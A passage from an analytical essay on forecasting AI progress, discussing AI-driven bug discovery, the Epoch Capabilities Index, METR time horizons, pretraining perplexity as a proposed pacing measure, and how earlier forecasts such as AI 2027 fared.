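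Mozilla's developers are confident that "the defects are finite" and expect defenders eventually to find them all. That would end attackers' long-standing advantage of needing only one flaw that defenders have missed. Results from curl support Mozilla's view to some extent, since earlier AI tools had left Mythos little to find there.

But developers keep adding code, and new code brings new flaws. Suppose a program starts with 500 flaws, gains 100 a year, and its developers find and fix half of those present each year. The number left falls to 300, then 200, 150 and 125, and eventually levels off at 100. In general, if a flaws arrive each year and developers remove a share r, the number left settles at

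a(1 − r)/r.

Raising r to 90 percent would leave about 11 flaws. Doubling the rate of new flaws would double the number left, whatever r is. If AI-written code becomes as complex as Mozilla fears, the difficulty of finding bugs could also grow faster than the tools improve.

In the first example, the number of flaws found each year falls from 300 to 100, although the tool is as good as ever. Forecasters should expect discoveries in well-maintained software to follow a similar pattern, surging as AI tools clear out old flaws and then falling towards the rate at which new ones appear. They shouldn't mistake that decline for a plateau in AI ability.

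Discovering a new kind of flaw would also increase the number of defects that people can recognize, even though the number in a program is finite at any moment. The processors that Spectre affected had been on sale for years before 2018, and nobody had counted their guessing mechanism as a defect.

### General indexes and time horizons

Forecasts of general capability often extend the trend of the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that this trend became about 90 percent steeper in April 2024, around the time developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning. Extending the earlier trend in a straight line would have greatly underestimated later progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives Epoch's frontier trend as 16.6 points a year. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above even the faster trend Epoch AI had fitted to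 reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra.

Extending the index's trend line by a year from 174 gives a score of about 191. It is hard to say what a model with that score could do, because the index doesn't account for how novel a task is. Past models' scores on similar tasks are a fair guide to performance on new instances of a known problem, but forecasting performance on a new kind of problem also requires assuming that general ability carries over.

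METR's time horizons, updated in November 2026, have the advantage of a concrete unit, the time a task takes a person. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, a 40-hour horizon would grow about tenfold in a year, to 400 hours by November 2027. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

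The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's earlier analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a measured horizon of 40 hours could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a somewhat longer doubling time of 4.8 months on a different set of tasks.

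Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. So going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress look less impressive, but for longer tasks the relation between time and difficulty is close to a straight line.

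The bigger problem is whether gains transfer to work that nobody can score automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks may not need a new kind of idea, but they do need judgement about what is worth doing or what makes an argument good.

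*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed 80 percent of the time, with data on real tasks at OpenAI and Google. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's data were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for comparable models and 41 times Google's. Naam's ratios for September 2026 imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

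Part of this gap could arise because some real requests are impossible to fulfil, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth of requests at every length were impossible, even a perfect model could complete at most 80 percent. The data also exclude Anthropic's models, which may be further ahead. Even so, a gap of more than thirtyfold is a strong reason not to read METR's horizons as forecasts of unsupervised office work.

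This supports the sceptics' conclusion that extrapolations overstate what is coming, but for a different reason. Most of the work inside these companies presumably also consists of new instances and combinations of known patterns. Models fall short on it because it is messy and hard to check, not because it needs a new kind of idea.

### Text prediction as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different way to track general ability, by measuring how well models predict text after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The usual measure is *loss*, the average prediction error that pretraining reduces, or *perplexity*, the exponential of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. Pachocki hopes that AI companies can agree on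 limits based partly on this measure, and stay within them until they can monitor their models better.

How well a model predicts text bears directly on premise 2, since prediction is the basic familiar skill that all its other abilities build on. OpenAI measures this on private code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, at which point models began to solve open mathematical problems. Better prediction of ordinary text and code thus came with success on problems whose answers were not in any text.

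Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), complains that no one on Earth foresaw which abilities would appear at which loss. The trend in the loss was no easier to predict. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the change is partly an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its set of test code is small.

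Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but objected that it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of Kaplan's examples, with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

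| Model | Loss after pretraining | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but their scores differed by 22 points. GPT-4.5 was the best at predicting text but scored 12 points below o3. Kaplan also points out that companies measure loss on their own code, so their figures aren't comparable, and that a limit on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

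Companies could also manipulate the perplexity figure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. If it gave that letter a probability of zero, its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite.

Ivanov estimates that perplexity misses about half of the progress in open-weight models (52 percent, with an interval of 35 to 75), because that share came from something other than better text prediction. Across 19 open-weight reasoning models, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. The share may differ for closed models.

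Loss works best for forecasting when combined with a model's release date. Ivanov's formula, which uses both, explains 90 percent of the variation in ECI scores. Adding the date accounts for improvements in later training, but neither input shows whether a model can produce new kinds of idea.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Several dated forecasts depended on one side of this dispute or the other. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, assumed that progress on software tasks would carry over quickly to AI research. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compared the scenario's early predictions with METR's horizons and with results on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems. The table adds later results and forecasts that models or their discoveries would stay within known limits.

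| Forecast | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025 | about 75% |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 80% time horizon of about 4 hours by the end of 2025 | 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | a large speed-up of AI research | about twofold at Anthropic, several months ahead of the scenario |
| ARC Prize, before GPT-6 Astra | people stay more efficient at ARC-AGI-3 | Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels |
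| LessWrong commenter, 2026 | research speeds up 1.5 to 2 times, not 10 | overall progress about 2 times, researchers' work perhaps 10 times |
| Mozilla, April 2026 | AI will not find entirely new forms of vulnerability | no clear example by December 2026 |

*AI 2027* was too optimistic about benchmarks and task lengths. The length of the tasks GPT-5 could complete would have had to grow nearly tenfold in four months to match the scenario. Naam finds that the scenario's task lengths later exceeded those inside OpenAI and Google by more than a hundredfold. Yet Mowshowitz puts the research speed-up at Anthropic several months ahead of the same scenario. If METR's estimate is right, the scenario also overestimated the task lengths AI had to reach before it could speed up research, and the two errors partly cancelled out.

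Forecasts that AI would hit a limit did badly when they named a specific test. ARC Prize's expectation and the experts' belief that the weaker Riemann hypothesis needed new concepts both failed soon after a strong enough model appeared. Cole Wyeth lost a bet on task lengths. Broader predictions, such as the one in *A Bear Case*, have lasted longer, partly because they are harder to refute. Mozilla's prediction has held, but for less than eight months, and new kinds of vulnerability are rare no matter who looks for them.

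These are a few forecasts that people happened to write down and check, so counting wins for each side would mean little. *Backtesting*, or fitting a method to older models and checking it on newer ones, gives a larger sample without years of waiting. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare six ways of predicting agents' benchmark scores. Some predict scores directly from release date or computing power, and others use a general measure of ability as an intermediate step.

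Researchers could test the three-part forecast in the same way. They would sort tasks into the three grades using only what people knew at some past date, predict each grade's success rate, and compare the predictions with later models' results. If a single general measure predicted all three grades equally well, forecasters could stop separating them.
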